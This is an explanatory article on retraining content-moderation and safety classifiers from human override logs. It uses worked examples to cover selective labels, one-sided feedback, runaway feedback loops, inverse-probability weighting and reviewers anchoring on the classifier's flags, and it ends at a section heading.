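# Retraining moderation and safety classifiers on human overrides

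## How classifiers, reviewers and override logs fit together

Content moderation means checking posts on an online service against its rules and removing or limiting those that break them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so they use classifiers, which are machine-learning models that score how likely a post is to break a particular rule, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier flags posts that score high enough. People check some of the flags, and when a person reverses the classifier's decision, the reversal is called an override.

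Platforms log overrides and often reuse them as training data, because a record of a model's mistakes, each with the right answer attached, should help improve the model. Human reviewers never see most items, and the value of the override data depends on how the rest reach them.

### One post through the system

Suppose someone uploads a post that insults an ethnic group. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey from Facebook's AI group, describes what typically happens next. A classifier scores the post as it arrives. If the score is very high, the system may remove the post at once. If the score is only fairly high, the system sends the post to paid reviewers and may rank it lower in other users' feeds in the meantime. If the score is low, the post stays up. Any user who sees the post can report it to reviewers, whatever its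 score, and the person who posted it can appeal if the platform takes it down.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, express this as a rule with two thresholds. Items scoring below the lower threshold pass automatically, the system acts automatically on those at or above the upper one, and a person reviews the rest. They assume that the scores are calibrated (95% of items scored 0.95 are violations) and that reviewers never err. Under those assumptions, all remaining errors are in the automatic decisions, and their expected number can be calculated from the scores. For example, a thousand passed posts with a score of 0.02 each should contain about twenty violations. Real reviewers do make mistakes, so the items they review will contain errors too.

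Deployed systems vary the rule. Pinterest's *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a single threshold to images that cheaper models left unresolved. Images below it pass, images at or above it go to a person, and staff audit a sample of those that passed. The simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) has no fixed threshold. It ranks posts by score, and moderators review as many from the top as their hours allow. If the platform cuts staff, the effective threshold rises even though the model hasn't changed.

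According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, software ranks the review queue so that posts that could cause offline harm and posts that are spreading fast come first, and the reviewer marks which policy a violating post breaks. Reviewers can pass hard cases to subject specialists (Meta, *How review teams work*), and Meta regularly audits a sample of reviewers' decisions (Meta, *Helping reviewers make the right calls*). TikTok also checks the labels that it uses to train models and measure violations. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator labels straightforward issues, such as clickbait, and quality staff recheck a random sample. For sexually suggestive content, two annotators work independently and a third settles any disagreement.

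The reviewer may no longer be a person. Meta (2026), in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, announced that newer AI systems would take over much repetitive review over the next few years, while people kept the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. By June, language models had replaced about half of the company's human review requests for the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying the Financial Times. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays complaints by Meta staff to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and wrongly take down posts. Meta answered that in its tests they make 13% fewer mistakes than humans. When a language model reviews a post and reverses the classifier, the override log records a disagreement between two models, which should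 not enter the training data as a human judgment.

AI companies use the same design to screen users' prompts and a model's answers instead of posts, and they can block an item instead of taking it down. In OpenAI's version, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a classifier scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, human annotators label a selection of real traffic, and internal auditors check the annotators.

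### Precision, recall and prevalence in a running example

A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 posts in a month, of which 10,000 break its hate-speech rule. The classifier flags 8,000 posts, and 7,200 of those break the rule. Reviewers see every flagged post. At first, nobody reports or audits the unflagged posts.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
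| Not flagged | 2,800 | 989,200 | 992,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, here 7,200 of 8,000, or 90%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that get flagged, here 7,200 of 10,000, or 72%. Prevalence is the share of all items that break the rule, here 1%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless at this prevalence, because the classifier scores 99.64% and one that never flagged anything would score 99%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited annotators. Only 0.04% of the prompts in their sample involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats, so annotators and auditors could agree almost all the time by agreeing on harmless text. For each category, the auditors therefore measured the annotators on ten items that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the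 model had scored above 50%.

Published figures depend on what is counted and what it is divided by. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram. If the platform in the example removed all 8,000 flagged posts unread, one removal in ten would be wrong, but the 800 wrongful removals would still be only 0.08% of its million posts. Meta gives a prevalence of 0.15% to 0.16% for violent and graphic content on Facebook, compared with 1% for violating content in the example. However, Halevy and colleagues define prevalence as the violating content that enforcement failed to catch, and on that definition the example's figure is about 0.28%. They add that counting posts is only the simplest way to measure prevalence, since some posts get many more views than others.

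Content counts as "violating" when it breaks the platform's own rules as the platform's staff apply them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, makes this explicit and points to a gap in the European Union's Digital Services Act. The law's reporting template calls for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals but doesn't specify what "accuracy" should be computed from. A platform could report the share of removals that were never overturned on appeal, which rises if the platform grants fewer appeals.

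The 800 false flags in the table are among 8,000 posts that people already read, but the 2,800 misses are spread across 992,000 posts that nobody reviews, about one miss in every 354 posts. The log therefore has no labels for the misses.

Two papers give some evidence of what such errors look like. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the most common false flags were tweets with crude or aggressive language that targeted no protected group. They made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets, averaged across languages. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 harmful posts that the social network Bluesky's automated system had missed, 22 of which had scored just below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch those 22, but the researchers had picked their candidates for resemblance to known harmful posts, so the sample has little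 bearing on misses that resemble nothing the system has seen.

### Four events that a log may call an override

The most common event, and the only one in the example so far, is a reviewer clearing a flagged post. If reviewers make no mistakes, the month's log contains 800 of these, and each is evidence that the classifier was too strict about something.

A reviewer can also remove a post that the classifier passed, but only if something other than the classifier, usually a user report or an audit, brings the post to a person. Agarwal and colleagues treat confirmed reports as a minimum count of misses. If users report 140 of the 2,800 missed posts and reviewers agree, the platform knows that it missed at least 140, but not how many more. The 140 also include only posts that users happened to see and object to.

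Successful appeals similarly set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, regardless of who chose to appeal, because in each one the platform has conceded that a removal was wrong. In Agarwal and colleagues' illustration, 47,000 reversals among a million removals mean that at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, provided every reversal corrected a mistake. Some may not have, because platforms also restore posts when the author supplies new evidence, when the policy changes, or out of goodwill. If a reviewer confirmed the classifier's flag and the appeal then succeeded, both the reviewer and the classifier were wrong, and the reviewer's earlier label may already be in the training set.

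Last, a quality checker may correct a reviewer. This is the event most easily counted against the classifier by mistake. Suppose the classifier flags a post, the reviewer clears it, and the checker decides that it did break the rule. A log that stores only "decision reversed" would count two overrides against the classifier, even though the final decision agrees with it. Whoever builds the training set has to compare the classifier's original decision with the last human one and ignore the number of reversals in between.

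### What a log entry should record

| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Score, and the threshold at the time | Telling a borderline case from a confident error |
| Model version | Leaving out mistakes that the current model no longer makes |
| Policy version, at the first decision and at review | Telling a classifier error from a change of rule |
| Why the item came to review (flag, report, appeal, random audit), and the review probability | Working out which items the entry can stand for |
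| Whether the reviewer saw the score or the flag | Judging how independent the label is |
| Who decided, and whether a person or a model | Finding reviewers who err in a consistent direction |
| Reason for the reversal, and the rule at issue | Dropping reversals that no one based on the content |

For each item, Pinterest's log, described by Gao and colleagues, stores the model version, score, threshold, route, outcome, source of the label and probability that an audit would have picked the item. They insist on recording the source because items sent to a person for a high score and items sent by an audit can't be treated as interchangeable samples. Agarwal and colleagues ask for the model and policy versions to be recorded at both the automated decision and the second review.

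The reason for an override is the field most often missing from older logs, if Agarwal and colleagues' example is typical. They describe a table that mixes posts restored after user appeals with posts restored in bulk sweeps, posts the platform had to restore, and posts restored after engineers withdrew a faulty classifier. Meta reports one such fault, a bug that briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025. If engineers correct a fault like this by restoring thousands of posts at once, a log without reasons gains thousands of "overrides" for posts that no reviewer looked at.

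The field for what the reviewer saw is useful because seeing the machine's findings can affect the reviewer's decision. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a trial on AI-generated product advertisements, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when the machine's findings were on screen and in 26% when they were hidden.

### Three sources of drift

Drift is a change over time in a classifier's decisions or accuracy. Some of it comes from changes in content, as new slang and new events appear. Halevy and colleagues stress that people who want to break the rules also learn how the platform catches them and adjust. A classifier that isn't updated gets worse under these conditions, and retraining it on recent overrides is a natural remedy.

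Policies also change. Chen and colleagues report that TikTok updates its annotation guidelines frequently, often every month. Halevy and colleagues describe how Facebook had to revise its guidance to reviewers to address bogus COVID-19 treatments. After such a change, an override from the month before may be correct only under the old rule, and training on it pulls the classifier back towards that rule.

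The system's own retraining is the remaining source and the most important one here. The classifier's scores determine which posts people review, the reviews become the training data, and the training data shape the next set of scores. Gao and colleagues warn that naive retraining on this feedback can amplify a model's blind spots instead of fixing them.

These can be hard to tell apart from the outside, and a change in measurement can be mistaken for any of them. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed review workflows, which altered how people labelled the measurement sample. A team that saw only the prevalence figures might have retrained its classifier in response to a change in its own reviewers' labelling.

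### The question about reuse

Meta said in January 2022 that when reviewers decide on a post, they are "simultaneously training and refining our technology", and it called this feedback loop vital to keeping its systems current. It did not explain there which decisions enter the training data or how much weight each gets.

At the end of the month, the platform in the example has 8,000 reviewed posts, all flagged by its classifier, of which reviewers confirmed 7,200 and cleared 800. Training on them might well lift precision above 90%, but nobody could tell from the log whether recall would rise from 72%, stay there or fall. When does training on overrides make a classifier better across all million posts, rather than only improving its agreement with reviewers on the posts it already flags?

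## Why retraining on reviewed items narrows what gets flagged

In the example, 90% of the posts in the log break the rule, compared with 1% of all posts on the platform. A model trained on the log learns mostly from violations but is then used to score posts that rarely break the rule.

Let x stand for everything the classifier can use about a post, such as its words and its author's history. Let Y = 1 if the post breaks the rule, and R = 1 if a person reviews it. The classifier should estimate P(Y = 1 | x), the chance that a post with features x breaks the rule. The log only provides P(Y = 1 | x, R = 1), the same chance among reviewed posts. The two are equal if review depends only on x, because the reviewed posts with features x are then a fair sample of all such posts. If nobody reviews posts with features x, the log provides no estimate for them, and the model has to extrapolate from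 other posts.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. Selective labels exist only for items that an earlier decision sent to a human or, more generally, where an earlier decision allowed the outcome to appear. The paper's main example is bail. A court finds out whether defendants return for trial only if the judge releases them, so court records can't show how the jailed defendants would have behaved. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve on.

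Recall computed from the example's log is 100%, because the classifier flagged all 7,200 of the reviewed violations. The true figure is 72%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves a version of this for comparisons between social groups. One common standard of fairness requires equal recall in each group, but the gap in recall computed on accepted cases is always zero, whatever the real gap.

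Lakkaraju and colleagues partly work around this problem by using differences between judges, since lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have jailed. A platform can use changes in its flagging threshold in a similar way, if the threshold has moved. When the threshold was low, reviewers labeled posts that the classifier would have passed at a higher threshold.

### What a learner can do with labels on one side only

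*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies a learner that judges items one at a time and finds out the right answer only for the items it accepts. The name comes from sorting apples, where you find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, so you never learn whether the ones you threw away were good. In moderation, flagging a post corresponds to tasting the apple, since it takes a reviewer's time and produces a label.

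A learner can cope with one-sided feedback, but it has to flag some posts that it predicts are harmless. Helmbold and colleagues' method takes an ordinary learner and randomly turns some of its "harmless" decisions into flags, less and less often over time. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) restates the method's guarantee. Suppose that with full feedback the ordinary learner would make at most M₊ false flags and M₋ misses. With one-sided feedback on T items, the converted learner makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average. If M₊ and M₋ are both 100 and T is a million, the bound rises from 200 mistakes to 20,100, which is about 2% of the items, and this share shrinks as T grows. The guarantee assumes that some rule available to the learner fits every label. Raman and colleagues prove a similar square-root bound for noisy labels, counting only the mistakes beyond those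 the best available rule would make. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* describes a learner that makes no random choices and has nearly the same rate of mistakes.

The narrowing is worse when violations are rare. Raman and colleagues compare two simple problems. In the first, only one item breaks the rule. A learner with full feedback misses it once and gets it right afterward. With one-sided feedback, a learner that never flags the item never gets feedback on it, and the unavoidable mistakes grow with the square root of T. In the second, every item except one breaks the rule, so the learner can flag everything, make one false flag and be right from then on. Most platforms are much closer to the first case.

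Whether this narrowing matters in practice depends on the learner and the data. Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) tested the idea on tasks such as spam filtering. Users never open mail that the filter marks as spam, so the flagged items go unlabelled, whereas in moderation the unflagged items do. One-sided feedback could severely degrade simple learners that update only on mistakes. Learners that also update on correct but uncertain decisions did well without modification, and the apple-tasting method, which randomly flips some decisions, requested more labels than necessary.

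Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a learner can make a permanent error when it sees labels only for the items it accepts. Their "greedy" learner retrains after each round on those items and makes no other adjustment. Suppose that one item in ten belongs to a type that shares no features with the rest, and that its true value is slightly above the cutoff. The learner starts with a random labelled sample, so its first estimate for this type is noisy and has a fixed chance of falling below the cutoff. If that happens, the learner accepts no more items of this type, and it never corrects the error because labels on other items carry no information about the type. In experiments on a standard census dataset, the greedy learner's total loss was 239 at one cutoff, compared with 145 for a method that also accepts items it is unsure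 about. At another cutoff, the losses were much closer, at 135 and 130.

The difference from Sculley's result is likely due to shared vocabulary. Most spam uses words that also appear in other mail, so a label on one message helps a classifier judge many others. A new insult that shares no words with known hate speech is closer to Jiang and colleagues' isolated type.

### Two ways to fill in the missing labels

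*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) puts a star in the learner's record wherever the learner rejected an item and so received no label. In the running example, the platform's record for the month has 8,000 labels and 992,000 stars, and the team preparing the training data must decide how to handle the stars.

One option is to delete those rows, which leaves a training set of 7,200 violations and 800 false flags. Suppose the old classifier flags mainly on slurs, so that nearly every post in the log contains one. A new model trained only on the log can't learn that slurs matter, because the log has almost no posts without them. It can learn to distinguish a slur used as an attack from one quoted in a news report, which would make it useful for checking posts that the old classifier has already flagged. If it were used on its own across a million posts, it would start from a 90% base rate of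 violations, with no ordinary posts in its training data.

The other choice is to count unreviewed posts as harmless. This keeps the ordinary posts in the training data, and only 2,800 of the 992,000 new labels (0.28%) are wrong, but those 2,800 posts make up 28% of all the violations on the platform.

The effect on the model is easy to derive. Let r(x) be the review probability, the chance that an item with features x is seen by a human reviewer. A post receives a positive label only if it breaks the rule and somebody reviews it. If review depends only on x, then

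P(positive label | x) = r(x) × P(Y = 1 | x).

When unreviewed posts are treated as non-violating, the model learns the right probability of a violation where people review every post with features x. Where they review half, it learns half that probability, and where they review none, it learns zero. The review rate r(x) depends on the old classifier's scores, so violating posts that the old classifier missed are labeled as non-violating in the new one's training data.

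### Three rounds of the loop

A second hypothetical platform has 10,000 hate-speech posts a month. Half contain open slurs and half are coded insults. A classifier trained on a random sample flags 80% of the slurs and 40% of the insults, and reviewers judge every flagged post correctly. The log gains 4,000 confirmed slurs and 2,000 confirmed insults, a two-to-one ratio, even though the two types are equally common on the platform.

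Each month the team trains a new model on that month's posts and counts everything unflagged as harmless. Assume that the model can tell slurs from coded insults, but cannot tell the insults that its predecessor flagged from those it missed, and likewise for slurs. If the classifier flagged a share fₜ of the insults in month t, only that share carries a positive label, and the new model's estimated probability for insults is fₜ times the right one. Lower estimates mean that fewer posts cross the threshold. How many fewer depends on how the scores are spread. A simple assumption is that the odds of a flag move in proportion to the estimate:

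fₜ₊₁ / (1 − fₜ₊₁) = O × fₜ

Here O is the odds of a flag when the labels are right, 0.8/0.2 = 4 for slurs and 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 for insults. The first retraining lowers the odds for insults to 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.267, a flag rate of 21%.

| | Slurs flagged | Insults flagged | Confirmed slurs per confirmed insult | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 40.0% | 2.0 | 60.0% |
| Round 1 | 76.2% | 21.1% | 3.6 | 48.6% |
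| Round 2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 | 43.8% |
| Round 3 | 75.1% | 7.6% | 9.9 | 41.3% |

The flag rate stops changing at f = 1 − 1/O, which is 75% for slurs. For insults the formula gives a negative number, so the rate keeps falling towards zero. Under this rule, any kind of violation that the original classifier caught less than half the time eventually stops being flagged.

The exact outcome depends on the assumptions. If the scores are spread twice as widely, the odds move with the square root of fₜ, and the rates settle at about 78% and 25%. A model flexible enough to relearn its predecessor's boundary exactly would stay at 80% and 40%, without learning anything about its misses. A platform could lower its threshold every month to keep confirming 6,000 violations. That slows the damage but produces more false flags, and the rates settle near 89% and 31%. Retraining doesn't raise the rate for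 insults above 40% in any of these cases.

Staff would have trouble noticing the narrowing, because reviewers still confirm most of what they see, and the drop in confirmed insults from 2,000 to 379 a month could also mean that users are posting fewer of them.

Deleting the unflagged posts instead would remove the false "harmless" labels but leave the two-to-one mix. A model too simple to fit both kinds well would fit slurs more closely than the other kind.

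The loop can also run through false positives. Suppose the team trains only on overrides, and the only overrides are flags that reviewers cleared. For a logistic classifier, a common type, a standard training step on a single post adds η(y − p)x to the model's weights, where η is the step size, y the label, p the model's current score and x the post's feature vector. A cleared flag has y = 0 and a high p, so the step lowers the scores of similar posts. A missed violation would have y = 1 and raise the scores of posts like it, but misses never enter the log, so every step makes the classifier more lenient.

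In the running example, suppose each round of retraining removes half of the false flags. Because posts near the threshold look alike, suppose also that the classifier misses one more real violation for each false flag removed. Over three rounds, precision rises from 90% to 94%, 97% and 98%, while recall falls from 72% to 68%, 66% and 65%. If the content never changed, recall would level off at 64% as the false flags ran out. But new topics bring new false flags, and each batch of corrections lowers scores again.

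### The same loop in predictive policing

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a loop of this type mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Predictive policing software sends officers where past records suggest crime, and the crimes those officers discover go into the records. Lum and Isaac had earlier simulated one such product, PredPol, on data from Oakland and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate.

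Ensign and colleagues model the process as an urn containing red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the one available officer patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is the system's estimate of A's share of the crime.

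If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. The share therefore doesn't reveal that the rates are equal. If the rates differ at all, for example 10% in A and 11% in B, the process ends up sending the officer to the neighbourhood with the higher rate every time, with probability 1.

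The reason is that the number of balls affects both where the officer goes and what the officer can find. If the urn holds n_A red and n_B black balls, and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next new ball is red is

λ_A·n_A / (λ_A·n_A + λ_B·n_B),

when an accurate system would add red balls at the rate λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). A small advantage for B brings more patrols, which find more crime, which adds to the advantage. In simulations with estimated drug-use rates for Oakland's two busiest regions, the right split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. The urn sent all of them there.

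Residents also report crimes, and these reports reach the police wherever the officer is. In the model, they add balls of both colours every day, which reduces the error in the estimate. They don't remove it, because discovered crimes are still added in proportion to patrols. When the two kinds of record are weighted equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60% for the busier Oakland region instead of 56.7%. The error disappears only if the system ignores discovered crimes, or if the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates and there is little to predict.

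User reports on a platform serve the same purpose as residents' calls, but probably less well. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report at the true crime rate. Users, however, report only what they see, and they see fewer suspicious posts when the platform ranks those posts lower in the feed.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding records in proportion to patrols. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the system should drop 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, A and B then contribute the same share of their crimes, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the urn simulations, the corrected process converged to the right split. They also applied the correction to PredPol by filtering only its input, and its predictions then fluctuated noisily around the right value.

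### When repeated retraining settles down

Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they score, as a classifier does when users learn to misspell the words it catches. Earlier work showed that repeatedly retraining on the newest data leads to a stable model if every item is labeled and the population doesn't react too strongly to each update. In October 2026, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo's *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* showed that this result fails when only items scoring above a threshold are labeled, even if the population doesn't react at all.

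The proof uses a toy case with two types of item, 90% with x = −1 and 10% with x = +1. All of them are positives, which in moderation means they all break the rule. The model has a single adjustable number θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It gives each item the score θx and flags items that score 0 or more. Raising θ makes the model more confident that the +1 items are positive and less confident that the −1 items are. If all the labels were available, the best choice would be θ = 0, because most items are of the −1 type. But with any θ above 0, only the +1 items are flagged and get labels, and all of those labels are positive. Retraining on them pushes θ to B, the value furthest from the best choice. The model then misses all the −1 items, which are 90% of the positives, even though every label in its training data is correct.

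This model is too crude to classify both types as positive with confidence, and a better one might avoid the error. The example shows how large the error can get, but not how often it occurs. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round for 400 rounds. A model retrained only on accepted applicants ended up further from the stable solution than their own method did. Another method, which reuses data from earlier rounds, did barely better than that model, which suggests that a platform can't solve the problem by keeping old logs.

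Their own method sets lower and upper limits on the probability that each unlabelled item is positive, and trains against a smooth approximation to the worse case. It stays within a bounded distance of the stable solution. The limits are narrow only if the modeller knows how quickly the probability can change between similar items, which can't be learned from a log of accepted items. The researchers assumed they knew this rate in the main experiments, and estimated it elsewhere from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

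Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, ask when a model can safely train on labels that earlier versions of itself produced. Counting unflagged posts as harmless is an example, because "harmless" was the old classifier's own decision. Suppose that each round adds m items with human labels and k items with labels from the current model. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can exceed the bias in its training data, where bias is any chosen statistic, such as the share of images that the model labels as female. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total bias never exceeds

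(m + k)/m × δ,

however many rounds there are. With half the labels from people, the limit is 2δ. With one in five, it is 5δ.

How much the predictions shift depends heavily on the size of δ. δ was small on a set of images in which half showed dogs. With the model supplying 80% of new labels, the share of images it classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, and accuracy improved. On photographs of activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. This rose to 97% after 16 rounds, or 95% when people supplied half of the new labels.

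A model tends to have a small δ if its labels reproduce the uncertainty in the data. Suppose that two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and the photographs give no way to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels them all as nurses, and the next model trains on those labels. If the model instead labeled a random two thirds as nurses and the rest as doctors, it would keep the proportions right. Applying a moderation threshold is like always choosing the most likely answer. With a threshold of 0.5, a post with a 40% chance of breaking the rule is labeled "harmless", and the label doesn't record the uncertainty.

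A platform could also use the formula to estimate how much human labelling it would need. If people labelled 10,000 posts drawn at random from each month's million, and the classifier labelled the rest, the limit would be 100δ. The 8,000 reviewed posts in the running example don't count towards m, because Taori and Hashimoto assume that the human-labelled items come from the same population as everything else. If those posts are the only ones people label, m is 0 and there is no limit.

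### Weighting by the review probability

Ensign and colleagues note that their correction is a variant of a method from survey statistics that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. The older method, now usually called inverse-probability weighting, keeps all the records and gives more weight to those that were unlikely to be collected.

Write πᵢ for the probability that post i gets a review and ℓᵢ for the model's training loss on it, meaning how badly its score fits the right label. The team would like to minimise the sum of ℓᵢ over all posts, but it can compute ℓᵢ only for the reviewed ones. So it divides each reviewed post's loss by πᵢ and adds up the results:

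Σ Rᵢ·ℓᵢ / πᵢ.

Rᵢ equals 1 if post i is reviewed, which happens with probability πᵢ, and 0 otherwise, so the average value of Rᵢ/πᵢ is πᵢ × (1/πᵢ) = 1. On average, the sum over reviewed posts, weighted by 1/πᵢ, therefore equals the unweighted sum over all posts. A reviewed post that had a 40% chance of review counts as 2.5 posts, representing itself and 1.5 similar posts that were not reviewed.

In the example with slurs and insults, each of the 4,000 confirmed slurs gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each of the 2,000 confirmed insults gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. Both groups then count as 5,000, which removes the two-to-one distortion before the loop can start. The harmless posts need weights as well. The weighting works only because, in the example, chance alone determined which slurs and which insults the classifier flagged.

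Small probabilities make the weighted sum unstable. If posts enter review independently, each contributes ℓᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ to the sum's variance, and this term grows without limit as πᵢ approaches zero. Suppose the platform in the running example adds a random audit of 2,000 of its 992,000 unflagged posts, which gives each audited post a weight of 496. The audit would find five or six of the 2,800 misses on average, and finding one more or one fewer would change the estimated total by 496. If a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless post as a violation, that error counts as 496 violations in the training data.

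With a fixed threshold and no audits or reports, every flagged post has a review probability of 1 and every other post has a probability of 0. Weighting posts by the inverse of that probability changes nothing, because all 8,000 posts in the log get a weight of 1. The unflagged posts would need a weight of 1/0, but none of them is in the log. Ensign and colleagues' correction avoids this problem because their urn model assigns patrols by random draw, so each neighbourhood has some chance of a visit.

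Statisticians call the missing condition overlap. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) need both overlap and selection that depends only on recorded features to recover an algorithm's true accuracy and fairness by weighting. In their lending simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues found that a more elaborate estimator for partly observed labels diverged, and they suspect that the hard threshold violated its assumptions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for selection often fail on data without overlap, even if the decision-makers use no hidden information.

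**Unrecorded information.** User reports give unflagged posts some chance of review, but they don't necessarily supply the missing overlap. People report posts because of what they know, and much of that information never reaches the classifier. For example, a user may know that an apparently friendly message comes from a stalker.

Suppose that users of the example platform report 200 unflagged posts, of which 140 break the rule and 60 don't. A team that can't predict from the text which posts users will report might give every unflagged post the same review probability, 200 in 992,000, and so weight each reported post by 4,960. The 140 violations would then count as 694,400, but only 2,800 unflagged posts actually break the rule. Users reported 5% of those violations, so each reported violation should count 20 times, and each of the 60 harmless posts should count about 16,500 times. But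 nobody can calculate these weights without knowing how many violations went unreported.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found what looks like this failure in medicine. They trained models to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, on data from patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test. Doctors sometimes order the test despite a normal-looking recording because of symptoms or blood results that the model doesn't see. These patients are often ill, so a model trained on tested patients can learn to treat a normal recording as a sign of danger.

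Among tested patients, the three models predicted who would need a procedure to restore blood flow with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) For untested patients, the outcome had to be heart attacks, deaths and similar events within 30 days, and the same models scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. The change of outcome may explain part of the drop. But in a simulation that used the same outcome for both groups, the score among untested patients was also 0.38. Weighting by a review probability estimated from the model's own inputs left the score at 0.38, while weighting by the true probability, which also reflected information only the doctors had, raised it to 0.64.

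A classifier that reads only the text of a post could make the same mistake with reported posts and learn that friendly messages are dangerous. Reported posts are still useful as examples of violations, but they can't represent unreported posts. A platform knows the probability that a post is reviewed for certain only when it sets that probability itself by choosing posts at random. Pinterest's log can support weighting because it stores that probability for each item.

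## How seeing the classifier's decision changes the reviewer's label

Weighting by the review probability corrects for which posts people review, but not for errors in their labels. Those labels are less reliable if the reviewer could see the classifier's decision. A reviewer who confirms a flag may have examined the post and reached the same view, or may have just trusted the flag, and the log records both the same way.

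Anchoring occurs when seeing a machine's suggestion shifts a reviewer's judgment toward it. Automation bias is the broader tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, such as removing a harmless post because the classifier flagged it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a violation because the classifier didn't flag it.

### How a wrong flag becomes training data

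Suppose the classifier flags a harmless joke as an attack, and the review screen shows the flag with the post. The reviewer is unsure and defers to the flag, so the log records a violation confirmed by a human. The team retrains on the log, and the new model gives similar jokes higher scores, which the next reviewers see.

In the running example, suppose reviewers accept 25% of the 800 wrong flags unexamined and judge everything else correctly. They then confirm 200 of those along with the 7,200 real violations, so the log holds 7,400 confirmations and 600 overrides. Measured precision is 92.5%, while true precision is still 90%. If P is the true precision and a is the share of wrong flags that reviewers accept unexamined,

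measured precision = P + a(1 − P).

The gap between measured and true precision is larger when the classifier is worse. If only half of its flags were right, the same reviewers would measure its precision at 62.5%.

Under these assumptions, an override is still strong evidence, because reviewers clear a post only after examining it. A confirmation is weaker evidence, because reviewers confirm every real violation but also a share *a* of the wrong flags. It therefore multiplies the odds of a real violation by 1/*a*. If *a* is 10%, the odds rise tenfold. If *a* is 50%, they only double, and if reviewers accept every flag, their agreement adds no information.

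The classifier's error can keep growing with each retraining if reviewers defer more to higher scores. Take a type of joke that breaks the rule 20% of the time but that the classifier scores at 55%, just above its threshold. If reviewers always accept half of the wrong flags, they label 60% of these jokes as violations (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). A model that learns this rate keeps flagging the jokes, but its score stays at 60% in later rounds. Suppose instead that reviewers accept wrong flags at a rate equal to the displayed score. Each retraining then turns a score s into 0.2 + 0.8s, so the score climbs from 55% to 64%, 71% and 77% in three rounds, and to 95% in ten. If reviewers ignored the score, the first retraining would bring it down to 20%.

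Anchoring on flags affects only flagged posts, so it can occur alongside the narrowing described in the previous section. For example, a classifier can become overconfident about jokes while its recall on coded insults falls.

### Labels made with and without suggestions

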